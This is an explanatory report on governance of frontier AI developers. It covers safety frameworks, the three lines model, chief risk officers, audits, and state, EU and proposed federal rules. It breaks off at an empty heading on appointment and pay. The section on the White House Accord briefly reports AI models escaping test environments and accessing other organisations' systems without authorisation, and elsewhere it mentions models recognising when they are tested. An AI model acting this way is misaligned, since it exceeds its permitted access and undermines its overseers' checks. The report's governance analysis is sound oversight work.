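# Chief Risk Officers and Independent Safety Audits for Frontier AI Developers

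## Why a published safety framework is not enough

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples, and laws usually define such companies by computing power, revenue or spending. All five publish a safety framework, which is a written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or injury, or of very large damage, but the exact threshold differs between frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade nine AI companies, reports that xAI sets its threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

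Most frameworks use if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and specifies the safeguards required once a model has it. Google DeepMind, for example, pairs the ability to automate AI research with the fourth level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer should hold the model back.

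Safety frameworks spread after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where companies signed voluntary commitments to write them. By late 2025, twelve companies had published one and six signatories had not. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since created legal duties based on them.

The frameworks cover oversight and revision, at least as aims. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight and to update the policy periodically among the frameworks' recurring elements. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends that firms specify their oversight mechanisms and their process for updates, in both cases "as appropriate". Such intentions require people inside the company whose job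 is to carry them out, and others who can tell if that hasn't happened.

### How frameworks fail

A company can fail to apply its framework, fail to keep it current, or decline to enforce it when enforcement would cost money.

xAI gives an example of a framework not applied. In July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although it had committed in its framework to share such results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report the episode and add a detail that makes it worse. xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published that August, left those thresholds out.

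OpenAI's framework shows how a safety framework can become outdated. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI's current version was still dated 15 April 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had issued new versions of theirs in April 2026. Between those dates, Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. An old date alone is weak evidence that a framework is outdated, since a well-drafted one might remain adequate for a year. But an earlier version of OpenAI's framework had provided for a dedicated team effort to add new categories of risk as they emerged, and Stelling and colleagues found no such process in the 2025 text.

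A company that writes its own safety framework can change the rules before they ever bind it. Pausing is the hardest test of such a framework, because the company loses revenue and possibly its lead. Anthropic used to commit to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it removed that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it now takes competitors' conduct into account. Anthropic explained the change publicly and at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do when they loosened their wording. It also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, to approve any decision in which the comparison with competitors plays a major role. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers nonetheless judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and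 Meta have also weakened their pause pledges.

A framework can fail even when the developer acts in good faith. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a pause would be extremely costly, so the people who judge whether the safeguards are adequate have strong reasons to conclude that they are. They may also tick the framework's boxes without asking whether the risk has gone down. Better wording would not remove that incentive, but having people who do not gain from the release make some of the judgments might.

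### One release decision, three lines

Banks and many other large companies divide risk work according to the three lines model. The people who take risks form the first line, those who advise and challenge them form the second, and internal auditors who check both form the third. The model dates from around 2000 and became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could apply the model.

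Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to release it next month.

The research lead and the product team are the first line, and they own the risk because they create it. They test the model for dangerous capabilities, compare the results with the framework's thresholds, add safeguards such as filters that block harmful requests, and document the remaining risk. Above them, middle managers and ultimately one executive, typically the chief technology officer or chief scientist, are also responsible for the risk, and everyone in this chain wants the model released.

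The write-up then goes to the second line, which consists of the risk management team and the legal and compliance staff. The chief risk officer is answerable for the process as a whole. The second line helps the researchers by drafting templates, explaining what the law requires and providing training. It also challenges their work. It might ask whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, whether a skilled attacker has tried to get past the filters, or why the first-line team read a borderline score as a pass. It does not decide whether to release the model, because making that decision would make it part of the first line. If the executive in charge wants to go ahead over its objections, the chief risk officer can take the matter to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

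Internal audit is the third line, and it has no vote on the release either. Its staff read the test records, sit in on meetings and interview the people involved to find out whether the first two lines did their work and whether their methods are sound. They could also hire outside specialists to attack the model and see what the company's own testers missed. The head of the team, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board's audit committee. In Schuett's account, the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risk is.

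Management runs the company day to day and includes both the first and second lines. The board of directors sets priorities, oversees management and can replace the chief executive, but its non-executive members work part-time and know mainly what the executives choose to tell them. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because some directors felt he had withheld information from them. He returned, and directors who had voted against him left. The case shows how much can depend on what a board knows, although Schuett cautions that many details are not public and that an internal audit team might have changed nothing.

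No frontier developer's published arrangements match this description exactly. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test reports and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee can reverse the leadership's decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. That officer also oversees the policy that governs those decisions, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role belongs to the first line or the second. Meta gives the decision to its Chief AI Officer or to a Director of Alignment and Risk who works under that officer. Google DeepMind refers to the "appropriate governance function" without naming it.

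The three lines model has critics even in banking. Critics cited by Schuett argue that risk-takers earn more by taking risks, that second-line staff are not independent enough of them and often know less about the business, and that internal audit is only as good as its auditors. They also argue that extra layers create false comfort, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% reported that their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. A survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The case for using the model at AI companies therefore rests mostly on reasoning about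 incentives and information. That reasoning is plausible, and many organisations already know how to run the model.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Developers and journalists use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

A model evaluation produces findings about the AI system, whoever does the testing. Testers might measure how much a model helps a novice plan how to produce a pathogen, or how often it breaks into a simulated network.

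Internal audit examines the company, checking whether the developer ran every test its framework lists, whether the results reached the decision-makers intact, and whether the method would have caught a dangerous capability. Schuett reserves the term for a standing team that is independent of management and reports to the board, and it has that meaning here. Outside corporate governance, people often use it for any check that a company's own staff carry out.

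An external audit is an examination by an outside body that has access to non-public information and issues a signed report. The auditor judges the company against criteria fixed beforehand, as an accounting firm judges financial statements against an accounting standard. Audits can be hard to distinguish from evaluations. Schuett counts METR as an auditor because it has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, though METR regards itself as a research organisation. Under the definitions used here, an outside group that only tests a model has done an external evaluation, which shows very little about whether the company keeps its promises.

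A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the framework and its controls reduce risk enough. Anthropic has committed to a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A developer could pass such a review every year even if its danger thresholds were far too high. OpenAI has committed to outside audits of only one part of its framework, the security controls that protect its more capable models.

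Timing can also weaken outside scrutiny. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing was complete only after a period of broad use inside the company, so the full results came too late to inform the decision to allow that use.

### What twelve developers put in writing

The most detailed comparison of frameworks comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI rated the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Several of these companies do not build frontier models, so the group is broader than the one most laws target.

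The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. A score of 0% means that the company's framework has nothing on the subject, and 50% means moderate coverage with important gaps. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier SaferAI proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three headings, and two more checked the results for consistency.

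The twelve companies' overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Governance scores ran from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. Eight companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, the rating's term for what other industries call a chief risk officer. Seven, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. The typical company also lagged furthest behind its peers' best practice in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is more a problem of adoption than invention, since banks have long had risk officers and audit committees. By contrast, nobody yet has a settled way to calculate the risk from a new AI model.

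The rating covers published documents, not conduct. A company may do less than it writes down, as xAI did with Grok 4, or more. When Schuett looked in 2022, the big technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit team, so a zero for Amazon or Meta probably means that its framework gives that team no role, not that it has no team. (Schuett also thought such teams often neglected the risks of AI to society, which would make the zero fair in substance.) The researchers also scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a promise to hire an auditor counts even if the auditor turns out to be incompetent. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second on governance with 38%, though the researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score.

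In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also published that December, outside reviewers found a persistent gap across the industry between companies' written safety frameworks and their actual practices. They listed independent oversight among the basic requirements that companies still failed to meet.

SaferAI revised its ranking in July 2026, so the figures above reflect late 2025. The Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its index the same month. The index uses SaferAI's indicators for frameworks, but its own panel of seven experts assigns the grades. The experts use their own judgment to weigh the evidence and give letter grades, so the 2026 results cannot be compared directly with the 2025 percentages. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The underlying evidence, which runs to 3 June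 2026, shows limited movement on governance. Anthropic still had the only dedicated executive risk role. Meta's new framework mentions "all lines of defense" and board oversight, but neither it nor the frameworks of Google DeepMind and xAI describe any internal or external audit. Like the older SaferAI rating, the index is based mainly on company disclosures, which the institute cannot verify.

### The smallest useful set of parts

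Five parts would fill most of the governance gaps that the rating exposed. The right-hand column gives the 2025 scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Part | Its job | How the 12 developers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | A named manager who answers for a particular risk | Microsoft 75%, Anthropic and NVIDIA 50%, the other nine 25% or less |
| Executive risk officer | Runs the second line and can go directly to the board | Anthropic 75%, three companies 25%, eight at zero |
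| Central risk function | Staff who coordinate risk work across the company | NVIDIA 50%, nine at zero |
| Board committee | Directors who oversee risk and can overrule management | OpenAI and Naver 90%, nine at 10% or less |
| External audit | Outsiders who check the company against its framework | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |

The parts depend on one another. Without risk owners, the risk officer has nobody in particular to challenge. Without a central team, the officer has to rely on the first line's analysis. Without a board committee to appeal to, the officer can object only to the executives who want the release. The committee needs an outside report to compare with what those executives tell it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for a similar arrangement, with separate responsibility for owning risks, monitoring them, overseeing them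 and giving assurance that the process works.

This minimum does not include internal audit, and a small developer might reasonably start without it. But then nobody inside the company checks the risk officer's work between external audits. Schuett argues that outside auditors cannot make up for this, because they lack context, see the company only at intervals and may never receive its most sensitive research. A large technology company with an internal audit team could extend that team's work to AI risk. A younger lab would have to build a team, or at least give one person the job and have them report to the board.

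## Which rules apply to which developers

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois has enacted a law that will require this starting in 2028. California and New York require published safety frameworks and incident reports, and the European Union asks companies to divide responsibility for risk internally. The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require more than any of these. Six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an auditor by 31 December, under an accord that carries no penalty.

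| Instrument | Who it covers | Main governance and audit duties | From when | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; report serious incidents within 15 days; no audit | January 2026 | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours; probably no audit | 1 January 2027 | Yes |
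| Illinois, SB 315 | "Large frontier developers" | Publish a safety framework and update it yearly; annual independent audit | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Signatories that provide the most capable general-purpose models | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk to specific people or bodies | August 2025 | The code is voluntary; the AI Act behind it is law |
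| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (SpaceX) | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor, a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; annual compliance audit | One year after enactment | Not yet law |
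| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | All of the above, plus a continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed auditor | One year after the government licenses the first available auditor | Not yet law |

### California, New York and Illinois

Under California's SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the failures described in the previous section can now have legal consequences. A large developer that released a model without reporting its test results, as xAI did with Grok 4, would be breaking the law as well as its own promise.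 But nobody audits developers for compliance, so the state has to rely on what companies publish and report, and on whistleblowers, whom the law protects.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. According to the payments news site The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026), the law uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

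Accounts differ on whether New York also requires an audit. Most law firms that have summarised the act list no audit, while one report mentions a single audit. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which would be true even if New York requires a single audit. A developer can probably assume that New York requires no audit, though its lawyers should check the final statute.

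Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed by votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it in July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework covering, among other things, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. They must also file disclosure statements, pay fees and send the state periodic summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security runs the reporting system in consultation with the attorney general.

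The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect. The delay gives auditors a year of conduct to examine and gives developers time to build the records that an audit needs.

### A worked example of coverage

A hypothetical developer earned $200 million last year and has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. It has trained one model above the 10²⁶ threshold.

The company's revenue is below $500 million, so neither California nor New York treats it as a large developer or requires it to publish a safety framework. Illinois requires audits only of "large frontier developers", a category the other two states define by revenue, so the company is presumably exempt from the audits too.

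The FRONTIER Act would apply to the company. The bill's "large" tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the preceding 36 months. The company's revenue last year alone was four times the minimum, and its AI spending is twice the minimum. It would therefore have to publish a framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. It would fall far short of the "very large" tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue.

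Counting spending makes sense because a company can build a dangerous model long before it earns much from it. But the bill puts a developer in the large tier only if it passes both the spending and revenue tests. A lab that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would stay out of that tier, however capable its models were. As a frontier developer, it would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on any model it deployed, but it would not need an audit.

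The double test can also exempt a company that the states now cover. Suppose a software company earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI in three years, enough to train one very large model. California would treat it as a large developer, but the FRONTIER Act would not, because its AI spending is below $1 billion.

Two details of the definitions could matter in borderline cases. The bill counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, which should stop a rich parent company from avoiding the rules by housing its AI work in a small subsidiary. But the literal definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", so a parent that owned the developer directly might fall outside it, apparently because of a drafting error. The bill also deliberately lets the official in charge raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower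 them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models back under the act.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act has no revenue test for this category.

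### Who has to be in charge

Of all these texts, only the European code mentions a chief risk officer, and it does so as an example.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to meet the act's requirements in another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

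Under the eighth commitment in that chapter, signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company and to give those people adequate resources. The code describes an arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee or another independent body oversees the risk management process. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, "e.g., a Chief Risk Officer", supports and monitors the process and may not also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance. This arrangement is close to the three lines model, and it is the closest current rules come to requiring an independent risk executive. A signatory could still use another title or structure if it could show that the alternative worked as well.

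American texts are vaguer. California's law requires a developer to explain its internal governance practices but lets the developer design them. New York's final text largely follows California's, and the official summary of the Illinois act refers only to "internal governance". The FRONTIER Act would require the compliance auditor to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. The auditor could therefore criticise a company whose safety lead has no authority. But the company could designate its head of research, and the audit provisions do not give the designated person a right to go to the board. The White House Accord does not mention any individual officer.

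### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon have published safety frameworks, but neither signed the accord.

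The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Companies that train and deploy frontier models "should implement" four layers of controls and auditing, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
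2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

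The reference to hacking follows recent disclosures by three developers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed broadly similar incidents.

Of the five parts listed at the end of the previous section, the accord includes a board committee and an external audit. Its internal team does roughly what an internal audit team would do. The accord has no executive risk officer and no named owners for particular risks, so most of the second line is missing. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also allows a company to hire a firm that only tests models and never examines the company itself.

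The accord is a statement of intent that creates no new regulatory requirements, sets no penalty and gives nobody the power to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that he suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

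The signing left open how much more should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The administration created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. Chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, it began work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates for the accord's commitments, which previously had none. The news site Semafor, which first reported the agreement, described the accord as "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*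 (2026). The White House published the list of dates that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets it out.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
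- "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make the promises easier to check, because it will be clear by New Year whether a company has hired an auditor. The promises are less specific about what the auditor will do. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The minimum standards also come a month after the auditors, so anyone hired in December will at first have little to audit against except the company's existing safety framework. And a team that will "monitor model safety" is more loosely defined than the accord's own second layer, which checks the people doing the monitoring, so a company could meet the December deadline by renaming its existing safety team.

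### The FRONTIER Act and its two tiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would turn several of these promises into legal duties. The text dates from 22 July 2026, and the bill is still pending in the House. If it isn't enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to introduce it again. Other federal proposals have not become law so far either. Opponents have blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board.

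The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, every frontier developer would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model it deploys. A developer in the large tier would also have to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, review it at least once a year, register with the Department of Commerce and hire an independent firm for an annual compliance audit. These duties would begin one year after enactment or 90 days after the developer first qualified, whichever came later. The bill would measure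 each developer's size on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company could enter the large tier between annual budgets and have 90 days to find an auditor.

The very large tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over 36 months. A company that averaged $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.4 billion in AI spending a year would qualify. Google and Meta each have many times the required revenue. The tiers are cumulative, so a very large developer would still need the annual compliance audit. It would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the government, to do an adequacy assessment.

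The two audits could reach opposite verdicts. For example, a developer's framework might allow release whenever a model fails to design a complete biological weapon unaided. If the developer tested for that honestly, it would pass the compliance audit. The verification organisation would have to consider whether the test was good enough, for instance because a model that only corrects an expert's mistakes could also be very dangerous. Under the bill's benchmark, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a difficult judgment to make in a signed report, because there is no settled way to calculate the risk. The verification organisation would report at least every six months and would also cover models that the company uses only internally. Some events, such as an imminent catastrophic risk, would trigger further steps outside this schedule.

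The adequacy assessments would start later than the compliance audits. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large developers would have to retain a verification organisation starting a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on the work. If Congress passed the bill in December 2026 and the department issued its first such licence on the day the rules were due, developers would have until about mid-2028 to sign a contract. The first report could come at the end of that year.

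### Should federal law replace the state audits?

The FRONTIER Act would also block the state laws it resembles. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so it appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new." States could still apply general laws, regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

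The White House had asked for something broader in March 2026. Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) describes a four-page outline for federal legislation that would supersede state AI laws. The administration presents the outline as part of an effort to "win the AI race". Congress has been wary of overriding state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, that ban offered no federal safety rules in return.

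Supporters of an override can argue that it would reduce duplication. A developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so if several states followed Illinois with their own audit rules, the same few qualified auditors might spend their time producing overlapping reports for different agencies. A federal office is also better placed to receive findings about weapons risks that nobody should publish. On paper, the bill's requirements also go further than the states' do. No state requires a licensed body to judge whether a framework is adequate, and the $200 million developer in the example above would face an audit for the first time. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and bring cases, although a federal case would take precedence.

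The objections mostly concern timing and how much would depend on one office. California's duties already apply. The House summary gives no separate start date for the override, and if it took effect on enactment, developers could go up to a year with neither the state duty nor the federal one. Some companies would also have lighter duties. The software company with $600 million in annual revenue would still have to publish model reports and report critical safety incidents, but it would no longer need a safety framework, and the states could not require one.

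The licensing system creates a more serious weakness, because the duty to undergo an adequacy assessment applies only once the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has licensed at least one verification organisation. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this new official, and an administration that disliked the law could delay licensing or find every applicant inadequate. The assessments would then never start, and Illinois could not impose its own version instead. The annual compliance audit would still be required, since it needs no licensed auditor.

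For the largest developers, the bill as written would probably produce stronger audits than Illinois law will, if the Commerce Department does what the bill requires of it. Congress could reduce the risk while keeping a single national standard by letting each state law stand until the matching federal duty begins, and by allowing the Under Secretary to lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

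## Appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board

The laws and bills described above give little guidance to a developer that decides to appoint a chief risk officer. The European code offers the post as an example, and the American texts leave the design to the company. American bank regulators, by contrast, have specified since 2014 what a large bank's risk officer does, whom the officer reports to and who approves the officer's pay.

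### The post in American banking

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the financial crisis, required the Federal Reserve to make the largest bank holding companies (corporations that own banks) set up risk committees on their boards. The Federal Reserve's 2014 rule, part of Regulation YY, also requires these companies to appoint a chief risk officer. The duty applies to companies with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023). The officer must have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms and must report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive, an arrangement known as a dual reporting line.

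The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks themselves. Its "heightened standards" are enforceable guidelines for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They define the chief risk officer's independence in more detail than the Federal Reserve's rule does.

| Question | Federal Reserve, Regulation YY | OCC heightened standards |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Directly to the risk committee and the chief executive | One level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board |
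| Appointment and dismissal | The company must appoint an officer with relevant experience | The board or its risk committee approves both |
| Pay | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | The board or its risk committee approves it |
| Disagreements | The officer reports deficiencies and emerging risks to the committee | Significant disagreements with the chief executive go to the board or its risk committee |
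| Power to block a decision | No explicit veto | No explicit veto |

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its standards to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* (2025). The agency could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex or unusually risky operations. The OCC's 2026 bulletins included no final version by 2 December. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that bank regulators have also told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than process and documentation. Critics of the banking precedent will therefore probably reply that regulators themselves now find some of these requirements too bureaucratic. But the proposal mainly concerns which banks need a chief risk officer, and banking still offers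 the most detailed design for the post.

### What the officer is responsible for

Under Regulation YY, the officer oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits and checks that business units stay within them. The officer also oversees the company's risk policies and the testing of its controls, and reports deficiencies and emerging risks to the risk committee.

At a frontier developer, the limits would be the capability thresholds in the safety framework. Testing the controls would include paying skilled people to try to get past a model's filters. An emerging risk might be an ability that no threshold covers, such as recognising when someone is testing the model.

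A developer has to decide how broad the job should be. The OCC's standards for banks cover credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance and strategic risk. An officer responsible for every kind of risk would be more senior and might notice, for instance, that a cash shortage was leading the company to release a model early. But lawsuits and outages come up every week, while the company may never have experienced a catastrophe, so the officer's attention would probably drift away from catastrophic risk. An officer who handles only catastrophic risk avoids this problem, but other executives may treat that person as a specialist they can leave out of meetings. A large company could split the work between officers. The OCC lets a bank have more than one chief risk officer, as long as each is one level below the chief executive.

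The company also has to decide who writes the safety framework. The OCC expects a bank's risk unit to design the risk framework and update it at least once a year, and the board or its risk committee to approve it. A developer could instead let its researchers write the framework and have the risk officer review it. The researchers know the models best, but they would be setting limits on their own work. Having the risk unit write the framework avoids that conflict, but it only works if the unit has enough technical staff to choose sensible thresholds. A small developer might have to move researchers into the unit for a year or two, and should then keep them from assessing projects they recently worked on.

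Regulation YY makes the chief risk officer responsible for "resolving" deficiencies as well as reporting them. This fits awkwardly with the officer's other duties, because an officer who personally repairs a faulty safeguard will later have to judge that repair. If each risk has its own owner, as Campos and colleagues propose, the risk officer can set a deadline for the owner's repair, check the result, and tell the committee if the owner misses the deadline.

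### Whom the officer reports to

An officer who reports only to the chief executive can usually settle a dispute in an afternoon and is likely to be present when executives discuss a release. But the chief executive controls what the board hears, which is a serious weakness when the chief executive is the one who wants to take the risk.

If the officer reports only to the board, the chief executive can't filter the reports. But the officer is then an outsider among the executives and may learn of plans late. Part-time directors also can't supervise the officer's daily work or settle a dispute over how to run a test. The job starts to resemble internal audit, which checks decisions instead of helping to shape them.

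The dual line is meant to combine access to information with access to the board. But the officer needs the chief executive's cooperation every day and may see the directors only a few times a year, so a tactful officer may keep disagreements out of the board papers. The OCC deals with this by making escalation a duty. If the risk unit's view of a risk differs significantly from a business unit's, it should tell both the chief executive and the board or its risk committee. It should also tell the board or the committee if its view differs from the chief executive's, or if the chief executive ignores the risk framework or fails to hold business units to it. Following this procedure is much easier for an officer than deciding alone to bypass the chief executive.

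Reporting to the board helps only if the directors want to take less risk than the chief executive does. Wishnick argues in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026) that bank shareholders rationally want more risk than is good for the public, because others bear part of the loss when a bank fails. He criticises the Federal Reserve for never requiring risk committees to put the public interest in safety first. The same problem arises at AI developers, since most victims of a catastrophe would own no shares in the company. The board could reduce this problem by adopting a written limit on catastrophic risk, which the officer could appeal to besides the directors' sense of what is good for the company.

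In a corporate group, it may be unclear which board the officer should report to. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, so an officer who reported only to the head of the AI unit might never reach the directors who control the unit's budget. Foreign banks with large American operations have a comparable problem. The Code of Federal Regulations requires their U.S. chief risk officer to work in the United States and to report to both the U.S. risk committee and the group's global chief risk officer. Similarly, an AI unit's officer could report to a board committee responsible for that unit and to the parent company's risk officer. The officer would then stay close to the researchers and could report to the parent company without going through the head of the unit.

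### Appointment, pay and dismissal

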